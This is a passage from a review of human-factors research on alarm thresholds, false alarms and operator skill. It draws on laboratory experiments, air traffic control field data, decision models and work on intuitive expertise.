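This almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. The researchers had expected people to check mainly when about half the alarms were true, because uncertainty is greatest then and is equally low when 10% or 90% are true. When 90% of alarms were true, people did often act without checking. But when only 10% were true, they checked almost every one, and nobody ignored nearly all of them. Participants apparently accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm but not a 10% risk of a miss, although they lost the same number of points for either error.

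People made the best decisions when the alarms were least reliable. They were right on 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, compared with 87% when 90% were true, because they checked the unreliable alarms and accepted the reliable ones. Checking took time, so participants in the three groups with the least reliable alarms placed about 61 orders per session, compared with about 75 in the first experiment, where they could not check.

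In a third experiment, with 60 participants, each check took longer, about 14 seconds. People checked slightly less, but the pattern was the same, and only 3 participants ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding another task had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, also with 60 participants, people had to exchange the coolant in a series of tanks as well as place orders and handle alarms. The group for whom 10% of alarms were true ignored most of them, and 3 of its 12 members ignored more than 90%. People still checked most alarms when 30% or 50% were true.

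The extra task also made people more likely to accept green lights, including wrong ones. In the second experiment, participants never checked green lights when 98% of them were correct, but checked about 40% when 93% were correct. In the fourth experiment, which added the task, the same drop in accuracy raised checking to only about 9%.

For some workers, checking alerts is the main task. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), participants classified simulated alarms from software that looks for attacks on computer networks. In one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other, 86% were. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and its precision (the share of alarms it classified as true that were true) was 47% lower.

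The drop in precision may not mean that people became worse at the task. Suppose an analyst recognises 80% of true alarms and wrongly accepts 20% of false ones. With no change in ability, the analyst's precision is 80% when half the alarms are true but 39% when 14% are true. The base-rate problem therefore affects the person's judgments as well as the machine's. The slower work is better evidence that the false alarms affected how people worked.

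### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Under Meyer's analysis, false alarms should harm compliance and misses should harm reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who each used a joystick to follow a moving target while monitoring a gauge for system failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and a failure occurred in half of the 30-second trials.

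One group had no aid and another had an aid that was always right. The other two groups each had an aid that was right in 60% of trials. One of these aids caught all 40 failures but gave a false alarm in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

| Aid | Students' d′ for failures | Average time to respond to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
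| Always right | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |

Students whose aid was prone to false alarms did worse than those with no aid. They agreed with 93% of the true alerts but took 1.69 seconds to respond to them, probably because they checked the gauge first. Students whose aid was prone to misses responded to its alerts in only 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid, so misses had not reduced their compliance.

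False alarms, however, reduced reliance. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. But their tracking of the target suffered even before the first alert in a trial, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. The average tracking error was 243 with false alarms, 182 with misses, and between 98 and 131 in the groups with no aid or a perfect one. The difference between false alarms and misses was not statistically significant.

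Dixon and colleagues suggest that people may notice false alarms more easily than misses, and so come to see the whole system as unreliable. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this idea by making both kinds of error equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green cue before each image and feedback after it. For some students, the red cues were correct 75% or 95% of the time, while the green cues stayed at 90%. For others, the accuracy of the green cues varied and the red cues stayed at 90%.

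Students' reliance on green cues depended on how accurate the red cues were, but the accuracy of green cues did not affect compliance with red ones. When only 75% of red cues were correct, the researchers found no reliance on green cues, even though 90% of those were correct. The students had feedback on every error, so false alarms being easier to notice could not alone explain the difference. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may pay closer attention to alerts than to silences, or may fear misses so much that any doubt about a system makes them stop trusting its silences.

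The effect does not appear in every experiment. In Manzey and colleagues' plant, the group with the highest share of false alarms relied on the green light more than the other groups did, as Meyer's analysis predicts. In that group, 98% of green lights were correct. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms weakened reliance, but they had not designed the experiments to test for this.

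### Student pilots and a lower threshold

Dixon and colleagues compared two extreme settings. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested a smaller change and came to view false alarms more favourably. They studied a proposed cockpit display that would show pilots nearby traffic and warn of conflicts. It would look further ahead than existing collision warnings, so its forecasts would be less certain.

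Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, a task that stood in for flying. A small traffic display in the corner of the screen showed a new aircraft every 10 seconds, 80 in each 14-minute session. If one was going to pass within 3 miles, the pilot had to click on it to resolve the conflict. An alert helped, but the pilots knew it made mistakes. The researchers told the pilots to give slightly more priority to flying.

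Twelve pilots used an alert with a neutral threshold, which gave as many misses as false alarms. Another twelve used an alert with a lower threshold, which gave four false alarms for every miss. The pilots' own results in the table are averages over all versions of the alert that each group used.

| | Neutral threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts the alert missed | 10 of 46 | 4 of 40 |
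| False alarms | 10 of 34 safe aircraft | 16 of 40 safe aircraft |
| Share of alerts that were true | 78% | 69% |
| Share of silences that were correct | 71% | 86% |
| Pilots' d′ for conflicts | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Error in the flying task | 274 | 245 |

The pilots with the lower threshold flew more accurately, as one would expect if they trusted that no alert meant no conflict and spent less time watching the traffic. They were also much better at telling conflicts from safe passes. The cry-wolf effect was small. Average response times did not differ significantly between the groups, but the pilots with more false alarms were about a second slower when the flying task was easy.

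Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers are justified in accepting more false alarms than misses. Pilots with a miss-prone alert have to keep watching the traffic themselves, while those with a false-alarm-prone alert only have to look at the display occasionally when it goes off. Designers usually set thresholds low because misses are more serious, and Wickens and Colcombe add that a low threshold can also help pilots with their other work.

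The large gain in detecting conflicts is harder to explain. The second alert was slightly more accurate, with a d′ of 1.54 instead of 1.33, but Wickens and Colcombe doubt that this could account for such a difference. Pilots who respond later also see more of the conflict develop, which makes it easier to judge, but the researchers leave much of the improvement unexplained. Each threshold was tested with a separate group of only twelve pilots, so differences between the groups may also have contributed.

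The experiment also compared a two-level alert, which was either on or off, with a three-level alert, which added an amber light or the words "traffic traffic" for doubtful cases. The middle level gave no overall benefit at either threshold, although the researchers had expected it to help pilots decide when they could safely finish what they were doing. With the neutral threshold, pilots using three levels flew slightly less accurately, and responded more slowly when the flying task was hard. With the low threshold, they became worse at judging conflicts when flying was hard.

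One reason may be that the middle level gave the pilots very little information. It appeared only for aircraft that would pass at 3 or 4 miles, and about half of these were conflicts. But Manzey and colleagues cite research in which graded alerts significantly improved decisions when people had no other information. The pilots could already see the traffic, so they may have needed the extra level less.

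With the neutral threshold, spoken alerts helped pilots detect conflicts without harming their flying. With the low threshold, pilots flew slightly worse with spoken alerts than with visual ones, although the difference was only marginally significant. Sound may be more disruptive when alerts are more frequent, because it draws pilots' attention even when they would prefer to wait.

Wickens and Colcombe tested a very different threshold from Dixon and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. With the usual correction for rates of exactly 0% and 100%, both imperfect aids in the Dixon experiment had a d′ of about 1.4, close to that of the pilots' alerts. The pilots' lower threshold gave false alarms on 40% of safe aircraft. Dixon's false-alarm-prone aid gave them on 80% of normal trials, and its gauge was harder to check than a traffic display. A moderate shift towards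 false alarms may therefore help, even though an extreme one does harm.

Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to much lower thresholds. About 70% of the alerts in their second experiment were true, compared with fewer than half in some real systems. Half of the simulated aircraft were on a conflicting course, far more than in real airspace. Participants also moved a cursor, which is only a rough substitute for flying.

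### How unreliable can an aid be before it does harm?

Some researchers have looked for a general accuracy limit below which people would do better without an aid. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made performance significantly better, significantly worse or neither, then fitted a line to the scores. The line crossed zero where the aid was right 70% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Wickens and Colcombe put the limit at about 75%, and note that people may keep depending on an aid that falls below it.

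*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the FAA, repeated the analysis with a stricter method, using effect sizes instead of statistical significance and leaving out studies that lacked a proper comparison. The 34 remaining comparisons, from 12 studies, gave a crossover at 65% reliability, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. An aid's reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much it helped.

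Even this estimate depends heavily on two studies, the only ones of the 12 that found any harm from an aid. The same research group ran both, using similar tasks, and one was the experiment with the deliberately difficult gauge. Without these two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossover. The 70% figure is therefore a weak basis for rejecting an alert that is right 65% of the time or accepting one that is right 75% of the time.

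The percentage of correct responses is also misleading when events are rare, because it includes all the times the system correctly gave no alert. Rein and colleagues encountered this problem with the FAA's Conflict Probe, which predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. Controllers generally believed that it gave too many false or nuisance alerts, and the FAA was considering whether to show its alerts on the main radar display.

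Whether the probe passed the 65% test depended on which correct non-alerts the researchers counted. It was above the upper end of the confidence interval when they counted every correct non-alert for aircraft that came within a certain distance of each other, and below the lower end when they counted none. Many of these non-alerts involved aircraft so far apart that no controller would have worried about them. Rein and colleagues argue that a correct response should count only if it gives the controller useful information.

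Predictive value avoids this problem because it excludes silences, but across the same studies it was not reliably related to how much an aid helped. The research therefore provides no general minimum for the share of alerts that must be true. Getty and colleagues found a change in behaviour between 39% and 25%, but only in one experiment, and Manzey and colleagues' results suggest that the limit would depend on workload and the opportunity to check alerts.

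An aid that passes the crossover test can also outperform the person using it. In the experiment with blurred digits, the cues alone had a d′ of 1.93 in the less reliable conditions and 3.03 in the more reliable ones. The students, who had both the cues and the images, averaged about 1.5 and 2.2, so they would have done better by following the cues every time.

### False alerts in air traffic control

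Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when a computer predicts, usually two or three minutes ahead, that two aircraft will come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records of 497 such alerts from five facilities. For each alert, they worked out whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long this took, and whether the two aircraft came closer than the required separation.

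Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. The researchers found no sign of a cry-wolf effect. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no less likely to respond at all, and losses of separation were no more common there. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, found a similar pattern in a wider set of alerts, with controllers not responding to most of them. Many alerts were so short that the controller must already have dealt with the problem or it must have resolved itself. When controllers did act on a problem, they had usually done so before the alert.

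Friedman-Berg and colleagues estimated how many conflict alerts and low-altitude warnings were unnecessary, both en route and in the busier airspace around airports.

| | Conflict alerts | Low-altitude warnings |
|---|---|---|
| En route | 62% unnecessary | 91% unnecessary |
| Around airports | 44% unnecessary | 61% unnecessary |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 47% found by Wickens and colleagues, because a true alert is still a nuisance if the controller has already told one of the aircraft to turn. It is therefore hard to tell whether a controller who doesn't respond to an alert is showing the cry-wolf effect or has already dealt with the conflict.

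Nearly all of a system's alerts can be false. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, studied a West African control centre that had 315 short-term conflict alerts in 11 months, about one a day. Experts judged 313 of them false. The causes included human errors and a misalignment in how the system combined aircraft positions from different sensors, so the centre could remove many false alerts without changing the threshold.

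Of the 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said false alerts increased their workload, and 10 said false alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. The survey does not show whether these controllers would respond more slowly to a true alert. Measuring that from the records would be nearly impossible, because there were only two true alerts in 11 months.

### Why controllers differ from students

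Laboratory and control-room results differ less when the alerts have similar predictive values. If 47% of conflict alerts are false, 53% are true. In the experiment by Getty and colleagues, people still responded quickly when only 39% of alerts were true. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, people whose alarms were 50% true checked most of them and ignored few. Based on these results, one would expect little cry-wolf effect among the US controllers. The laboratory studies with the strongest effects used less reliable alerts or gave people no easy way to check them.

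Controllers also have information independent of the alert, because they already watch the aircraft involved and their main job is planning how to keep them apart. Checking an alert may take only a glance. The students in the simulated plant could not check alerts at all in the first experiment, and when they could, they had to leave another task for 8 seconds.

Training may also matter. Most of the experiments used students who had practised for a few minutes, while controllers have spent years learning which situations are dangerous. One of the studies that Rein and colleagues collected tested certified controllers. Their performance improved significantly with an aid that caught every conflict but gave some false alarms, and hardly changed with one that gave no false alarms but missed a third of the conflicts. This is closer to the result for Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots than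 to the harm in the experiment with the difficult gauge.

The consequences of errors also differ. Manzey and colleagues penalized students equally for misses and false alarms, which made it rational to ignore most alarms when few were true. A controller who ignores a true conflict alert risks a collision. Even with equal penalties, the students tried harder to avoid misses than false alarms, and real consequences would probably strengthen this tendency.

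The cry-wolf effect is most likely to return when workload is high. When Manzey and colleagues added another task, people began to ignore unreliable alarms again even though they could still check them. Bliss and Dunn (2000) also found a stronger cry-wolf effect under high workload. Controllers might therefore check an alert carefully on a quiet shift but give it less attention on a busy one, when they are also more likely to have missed the conflict themselves.

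The field evidence compares false alert rates at only five facilities, and the comparison would not have revealed an effect if false alerts had slowed controllers equally at all five. Controllers also often acted before the alert, and those cases do not show how people respond to alerts. The 497 alerts may therefore include very few cases in which the controller had not noticed the conflict, which is when alerts matter most and a cry-wolf effect would do the most harm.

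## Should a skilled operator get more alerts or fewer?

### The machine and the operator as a team

An alert about a conflict is valuable mainly when the controller has not already seen the conflict. The best threshold for an operator therefore depends on what that operator would do without the alert, as well as on how well the system detects problems.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the operator and the alerting system as two detectors that watch the same process through partly related noise. They showed that the machine and operator together do best with a different threshold from the one designers usually choose, which gives the machine alone the best balance of hits and false alarms. They also showed that taking the operator's workload into account when setting the threshold can bring large gains.

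Suppose 10 of every 1,000 cases contain an event, the detector has a d′ of 2, and a miss is 10 times as bad as a needless action. If the machine acts by itself, the best criterion is 9.9. Now suppose a skilled operator checks each alert before anyone acts and always reaches the right answer, and that each check is a tenth as bad as a needless action. An alert is then worthwhile whenever the probability of an event is above 1%. This lowers the best criterion to 1, so the detector should issue more alerts.

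| Per 1,000 checks | Criterion of 9.9 | Criterion of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Events caught, out of 10 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| False alarms | 16 | 157 |
| Loss if the machine acts by itself | 72 | 173 |
| Loss if the operator checks each alert | 58 | 32 |

The pair loses nearly twice as much as it needs to if the machine uses the threshold that would be best for it alone. But the lower threshold gives the operator about 165 alerts to check instead of 20. If the operator is so busy that each check adds as much loss as a needless action, the best criterion rises to 11, slightly above the best setting for the machine alone. Wickens and Colcombe cite another result of Sorkin and Woods, that the pair may outperform the person alone only if the machine's false alarm rate is fairly low. A heavy workload may help explain this.

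### How much can the machine add?

Some operators can judge the situation themselves, but not with certainty. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best performance such an operator can reach with an aid that either gives an alert or stays silent. To reach it, the operator should accept weaker evidence of an event than usual after an alert and demand stronger evidence after silence.

In one of their examples, the person and the aid both have a d′ of 1, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. Without the aid, the person should report an event if the evidence is at least 0.5 times as likely with the event as without it. This criterion should fall to about 0.27 after an alert and rise to about 1.37 after silence. The size of the shift depends only on how informative the aid is, ranging from no shift with a useless aid to ignoring one's own evidence with a perfect one.

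If the person makes the right shift and the aid's threshold is the best one for the pair, the combined sensitivity is approximately

combined d′ = √(dH² + dA² − 0.3 × dH × dA)

where dH is the person's d′ and dA is the aid's. The last term reflects the information lost when the aid reduces its reading to an alert or silence. Meyer and Kuchar's full calculation gives the following values, and the formula comes within 0.04 of each.

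| Person's d′ | Aid's d′ | Best combined d′ | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.06 | 0.06 |

The aid adds most when it and the operator are about equally good. When one is twice as good as the other, the weaker one adds almost nothing.

Even these gains are probably overestimates for most workplaces. The calculation assumes that the person and the aid have independent information, but a controller and a conflict alert both depend on the same radar. The calculation also leaves out workload. A skilled operator who learns little from the aid's judgment may still benefit from an alert that draws attention to a neglected part of the screen.

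### When trust is misplaced

If an operator gives the aid too much or too little weight, the two together can do worse than the better of them would alone. In Meyer and Kuchar's model, trust is how much the operator's criterion differs between an alert and silence. The pair's performance approaches that of the operator alone when trust is too low, and that of the aid alone when it is too high.

If the person has a d′ of 1 and the aid has a d′ of 2, ideal trust raises the pair's d′ 0.06 above the aid's, but ignoring the aid leaves it 1 below. If the aid has a d′ of only 0.5, ideal trust raises the pair's d′ 0.08 above the person's, but blind trust leaves it 0.5 below. When both have a d′ of 1, misplaced trust loses only the possible gain of 0.3, because either alone would still score 1. The risk is therefore that a skilled operator will believe a poor aid or an unskilled operator will overrule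 a good one.

Meyer and Kuchar's review of experiments found that people tended to give too little weight to good aids and too much to useless ones. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) measured how much of a good aid's value people use. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, sometimes with an aid that was right 93% of the time.

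The researchers compared the results with seven ways of combining two judgments. The best was to weight each judgment by its quality, and one of the simplest was to follow the better of the two. People's performance came closest to the two least efficient methods. Their performance was about the same whether the aid showed only its answer or also the strength of its evidence.

Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, varied the reliability of the aid and the difficulty of the task in an experiment with 127 people. Performance fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. If a hard task affects people the way a lack of skill does, novices may waste the most help even though they need it most.

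### A break-even probability that includes the operator

The formulas for d′ measure how well an operator and an alert system together can tell events from non-events. Whether an alert is worth the interruption also depends on what the operator does after it.

Suppose a machine estimates the probability of an event as q. An alert costs the operator c in lost time and attention, whether or not it is true. An event causes a loss of L unless the operator prevents it, and the alert raises the operator's chance of preventing it by D. If there is no event, the operator might still intervene, and the expected harm from this is h. The expected benefit of the alert is q × L × D, and its expected cost is c + (1 − q) × h. The alert is therefore worthwhile when

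q > (c + h) / (L × D + h)

When the machine was judged alone, the break-even probability depended on the full loss from a miss, but with an operator it depends only on the part of the loss that the alert would prevent. The table applies the formula to three invented operators, with a loss of 1,000 and an interruption penalty of 1. The last column assumes a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a detector with a d′ of 3.

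| Operator | Chance of preventing the loss without an alert | Chance with an alert | D | h | Break-even probability | Alerts per 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert busy with other work | 10% | 90% | 0.8 | 4 | 0.6% | 182 |
| Expert already watching | 85% | 95% | 0.1 | 4 | 4.8% | 31 |
| Novice | 10% | 35% | 0.25 | 20 | 7.8% | 20 |

The busy expert should get about nine times as many alerts as the novice, as the rule of thumb predicts, but the expert who is already watching should get only slightly more than the novice. The two experts could be the same person, with the same skill, at different times of day. Skill raises the chance of preventing the loss both with and without an alert, and D is the difference between those two chances.

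Being busy also makes an interruption more harmful, which raises the threshold. In this example the effect is small. The harm from interrupting the busy expert would have to be about 35 instead of 1 before their break-even probability matched the watching expert's. The balance would be different if the loss were smaller or if the operator's other work were critical, as during a take-off.

The novice has a high break-even probability because they have a low chance of acting well on a true alert and a high risk of doing harm after a false one. If training reduced h from 20 to 4, the break-even probability would fall to 2.0%; if clear instructions raised D to 0.8 but h stayed at 20, it would fall to 2.6%. Both figures are below the watching expert's break-even probability.

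When the right response is easy and harmless, an unskilled person may need the lowest threshold. Someone asleep in a burning house has almost no chance of noticing the fire and only has to wake up and leave. With a D of 0.9 and an h of 1, the break-even probability is 0.2%.

The formula treats D as fixed, but D can fall if the operator stops responding to alerts. At the busy expert's threshold, only about 8 of the 182 alerts would be true. In Manzey and colleagues' simulated plant, people with an extra task ignored most alarms when 10% were true. If so many false alarms halved the expert's D to 0.4, the break-even probability would double to 1.2%. Designers therefore have to work out the threshold and the operator's behaviour together. A designer who measures D during a short trial with few false alarms will probably set the threshold too low.

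### Two theories about drivers

Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, describe two plausible theories about collision alerts in cars. According to one, novice drivers need a low threshold because they often miss signs of danger, while experts need a higher one because they see most dangers themselves and frequent false alarms could tire them or lead them to ignore alerts.

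According to the other theory, novices should have the higher threshold because they may brake suddenly in response to false alarms, which experts can easily ignore. The first theory assumes that an alert makes more difference to a novice's chance of avoiding a collision than to an expert's (a larger D). The second assumes that novices do more harm than experts after a false alarm (a larger h). Researchers have documented both effects, so the right setting depends on which is stronger in a particular car and on particular roads.

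Gadala and colleagues point out that weather could reverse the answer. In the rain, experts see less and may need alerts for more dangers, and sudden braking by novices becomes more dangerous. A setting based only on the driver's skill would then be wrong for part of the year.

### An experiment with a spell checker

Gadala and colleagues ran an experiment with 47 people, mostly students, to test whether the best threshold depends on both skill and difficulty. Each person corrected four texts of about 650 words with a simulated spell checker, which marked suspect words in red but suggested no corrections. The two hard texts had more words with unusual spelling patterns than the two easy ones. Participants had 6 minutes for each easy text and 9 for each hard one, and knew that the spell checker made mistakes.

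Each person used a low threshold for one easy and one hard text, and a high threshold for the other two. The total number of machine errors was the same at both thresholds, so only the balance between misses and false alarms changed.

| | Misspellings marked | Correct words marked |
|---|---|---|
| Easy text, low threshold | 13 of 13 | 9 |
| Easy text, high threshold | 7 of 13 | 3 |
| Hard text, low threshold | 17 of 17 | 12 |
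| Hard text, high threshold | 10 of 17 | 5 |

Averaged over everyone, the threshold made little difference to how many errors people left in a text. In an easy text, they left 6.8 errors with the low threshold and 7.5 with the high one. In a hard text, they left 11.6 with the low threshold and 12.0 with the high one.

The effect of the threshold depended on people's ability and the difficulty of the text. On easy texts, the more able half made 30% fewer errors with the low threshold, while the less able half did better with the high one. On hard texts, the less able half did better with the low threshold, and the threshold made almost no difference to the more able half. Gadala and colleagues suggest that some words in the hard texts were so difficult that even good spellers could not decide what to do about them, whether or not the machine had marked them.

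The statistical support for this pattern is uneven. The researchers measured ability in two ways, by a separate dictation test and by the number of errors left in the four texts. They counted errors in two ways, by whether the final word was right and by whether the person had correctly detected a problem. They analysed easy and hard texts separately, which gave eight tests of whether the better threshold depended on ability.

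Only one of the eight tests was significant (p = 0.040). It used easy texts, measured ability by editing errors and counted whether the final word was right. The same test with ability measured by dictation was not significant (p = 0.098). The tests that used hard texts or counted correct detection were not significant either.

Gadala and colleagues found stronger support for a more complicated claim, that difficulty changes how ability affects which threshold is better. Three of the four tests of this claim were significant, and the fourth narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

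The editing score is also a weak measure of skill in this experiment, because it came from the same texts as the results. Someone who happened to do badly with the low threshold would count as less able and would also appear to do better with the high one. The dictation test avoids this problem, and both tests of the more complicated claim that used dictation scores were significant. The experiment therefore provides reasonable evidence that no single threshold suits everyone, but weaker evidence about who should get which threshold.

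Better spellers were no better at handling false alarms. People with higher dictation scores left fewer misspellings uncorrected across the four texts than the others did (23 compared with 36), but they introduced about as many errors into correct words (7.3 compared with 7.6). An organisation that selects operators for their knowledge of the process may similarly find that they are no better than others at rejecting false alerts.

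Participants could not tell which threshold helped them. Among the 35 who preferred one setting, about as many chose the one that was worse for them as would be expected by chance. More able participants chose no better, nor did those for whom the setting made a large difference. Participants gave their preferences afterwards, without seeing their results, so the experiment does not show how well people would choose with feedback.

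### When silence misleads an expert

A high threshold can harm skilled operators in ways the spell-checker averages do not show. Gadala and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Povyakalo and others of a computer aid for reading mammograms (X-ray images used to look for breast cancer). The aid helped less able readers more than able ones, mainly with easier cancers, but it made the more able readers less likely to detect difficult cancers. Galletta and colleagues found a similar pattern with spell checkers in 2005.

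Galletta and colleagues blamed laziness or excessive reliance on the machine. Gadala and colleagues offer another explanation. An able reader who sees a faint sign of cancer may hesitate, then dismiss it because the machine gave no alert. A less able reader would not have noticed the sign, so the lack of an alert does no further harm. This is a reason to give experts a lower alert threshold for difficult cases, or at least to make clear that the lack of an alert means little in those cases.

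False alarms can also distract professionals. Gadala and colleagues cite a study by Zheng and colleagues (2001) of people reading mammograms, in which a higher rate of false prompts led readers to miss more possible cancers in areas without a prompt. Lowering the threshold would prevent some cases where the absence of an alert misleads the operator, but it would make this distraction worse. Designers have to measure which effect is larger in each system.

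### Why better operators get worse alerts

Skill can also change how often dangerous events occur. Gadala and colleagues cite Meyer and Bitan's *Why better operators receive worse warnings* (2002), which explains how this happens in processes that people control. A good operator notices a tank getting too warm and cools it before it reaches the danger level. This leaves fewer dangerous events to detect, but the detector still raises false alarms at the same rate.

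Suppose a detector catches 90% of events and gives a false alarm on 5% of normal checks. With an unskilled operator, 100 of every 1,000 checks contain an event, so there are 90 true alerts and 45 false ones. With a skilled operator, only 10 of every 1,000 checks contain an event, so there are 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones. The share of alerts that are true falls from 67% to 15%, although the detector has not changed.

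The skilled operator gets fewer alerts in total but has more reason to doubt each one, because real problems are rarer on that operator's shift. A manager who compares the shift with a less skilled operator's might mistake the effects of this low base rate for a faulty detector, or for carelessness if the skilled operator responds slowly.

This effect is a reason to raise the threshold for better operators. In the example, the odds of an event before any reading are 11 times lower under the skilled operator, so a reading has to be 11 times stronger as evidence to justify an alert at the same break-even probability. A threshold that suited an operator in the first month may give too many false alarms a year later.

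The effect disappears when the operator cannot influence how often the event occurs. Better flying does little to stop an angle-of-attack sensor from developing a defect, so skilled and unskilled pilots should see about the same share of true sensor alerts. Skill matters much more for a collision warning in a car, because a careful driver gets into fewer dangerous situations. A low threshold for skilled operators is therefore easier to justify in aircraft sensor checks than in many other predictable settings.

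### Experience and response time

Organisations rarely know an operator's D or h, and may use years of service as a substitute. In *The Impact of Alerting Design on Air Traffic Controllers’ Response*, Kearney, Li and Lin (2016) tested whether experience affects how quickly controllers respond to alerts. They studied 77 qualified controllers at Shannon and Dublin with 1 to 40 years of experience.

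The controllers' usual system used the same four beeps for three kinds of alert: two aircraft on conflicting courses, an aircraft entering restricted airspace, and an aircraft too low. Some participants heard these beeps, and others heard a new alert that included the word "conflict", "airspace" or "altitude". They then had to mark the aircraft concerned on a picture of a radar screen.

| Average response time | Under ten years' experience | Over ten years' experience |
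|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 3.6 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Restricted airspace | 2.8 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| Low altitude | 2.8 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

Experience had no significant main effect on response time, including for conflict and airspace alerts. Using spoken words in alerts, however, reduced the average response time from 4.0 to 2.7 seconds, and from 5.2 to 2.6 seconds for conflicts. The benefit was about the same for both experience groups.

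Skill may still matter despite these results, because the study did not compare experts with beginners. Its "novices" were licensed controllers, some with several years of experience. Every alert was true, and participants only had to find the aircraft, not decide what to tell the pilots. The task therefore did not test the two abilities that matter most for setting a threshold, which are telling true alerts from false ones and acting well on the true ones. The study is better evidence that years of service are a poor basis for giving qualified staff different thresholds, and that a clearer alert can help everyone without a change in the threshold.

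### Skill depends on predictability

People can become skilled only at some tasks, but the rule of thumb treats predictability and operator skill as separate variables. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to identify the tasks at which people can become skilled. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied how experts such as firefighters make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree but reached a common position.

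In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree", Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have enough practice to learn these cues, with quick and clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. In one study, they detected life-threatening infections before blood tests did, although at first they could not explain how.

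Predicting the price of a single share fails the first condition. Kahneman and Klein argue that if public information reliably predicted the price, the price would already reflect it. They therefore have more reason to trust a nurse's intuition about an infant than a trader's about a stock. People can still guess correctly by chance, and those who do may become confident without being skilled.

Shanteau's 1992 review, which Kahneman and Klein cite, found a similar division between occupations. Test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and insurance analysts showed real expertise. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work but not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging hard data such as unpaid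 invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. It suggests that a threshold should depend on the operator's skill with a particular kind of alert, not on seniority. Even the experienced captain of the second Transavia flight, who had never faced a failure so late in the take-off run, may have been closer to a novice than an expert for that alert.

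Operators' confidence is a poor guide to the limits of their skill. Kahneman and Klein found that people cannot reliably distinguish their correct intuitions from faulty ones, so asking operators how well they handle an alert is not enough to identify those limits.

Operators often get poor feedback on whether an alert was correct. A controller who turns an aircraft after a conflict alert may never learn whether the two aircraft would have come too close. If the controller always acts, every alert is followed by a safe outcome and may seem useful. Even when events are predictable, a controller with years of practice may then have little skill at telling true alerts from false ones, unless someone later reconstructs what would have happened without the turn.

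People can develop skill in an uncertain environment. Kahneman and Klein's example is poker, where a good player often loses a hand but reliably makes better bets. Similarly, a process may vary too much for a simple forecast and still contain cues that an experienced person can learn. This matters for setting thresholds because an "unpredictable" process may have noisy cues or no useful cues at all.

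### The four combinations

Skill depends on valid cues, so predictable environments often have skilled operators, and unpredictable ones often have nobody skilled at forecasting. Aircraft sensor checks and trading differ in both predictability and the skill people can acquire, so comparing them cannot show which difference justifies a different threshold.

When the environment is predictable and the operator is skilled, the rule's low threshold makes sense if the operator is busy or cannot easily see the problem. Pilots watching the runway are unlikely to keep comparing the left and right airspeed displays, so an alert can help them a lot. The case for a low threshold is weaker when experts already watch the process, as air traffic controllers do.

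The best threshold may change as automation takes over more of the work. Kahneman and Klein note that algorithms can outperform people in very predictable environments because people's attention occasionally lapses. They add that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. An expert who used to watch the process may then resemble the busy expert in the earlier example, whose break-even probability was 0.6% instead of 4.8%. The system should alert this expert more readily than before, at least until lack of practice starts to reduce their skill.

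When the environment is predictable but the operator is unskilled, the operator often lacks practice, which training can fix. In the meantime, a high threshold protects the novice from false alarms but also leaves fewer alerts to learn from. Gadala and colleagues cite Parasuraman and colleagues' suggestion that false alarms can sometimes help train people's reactions. Simulated alerts can provide this practice without disrupting real work. A high threshold is unnecessary if the response is as simple as leaving a burning building.

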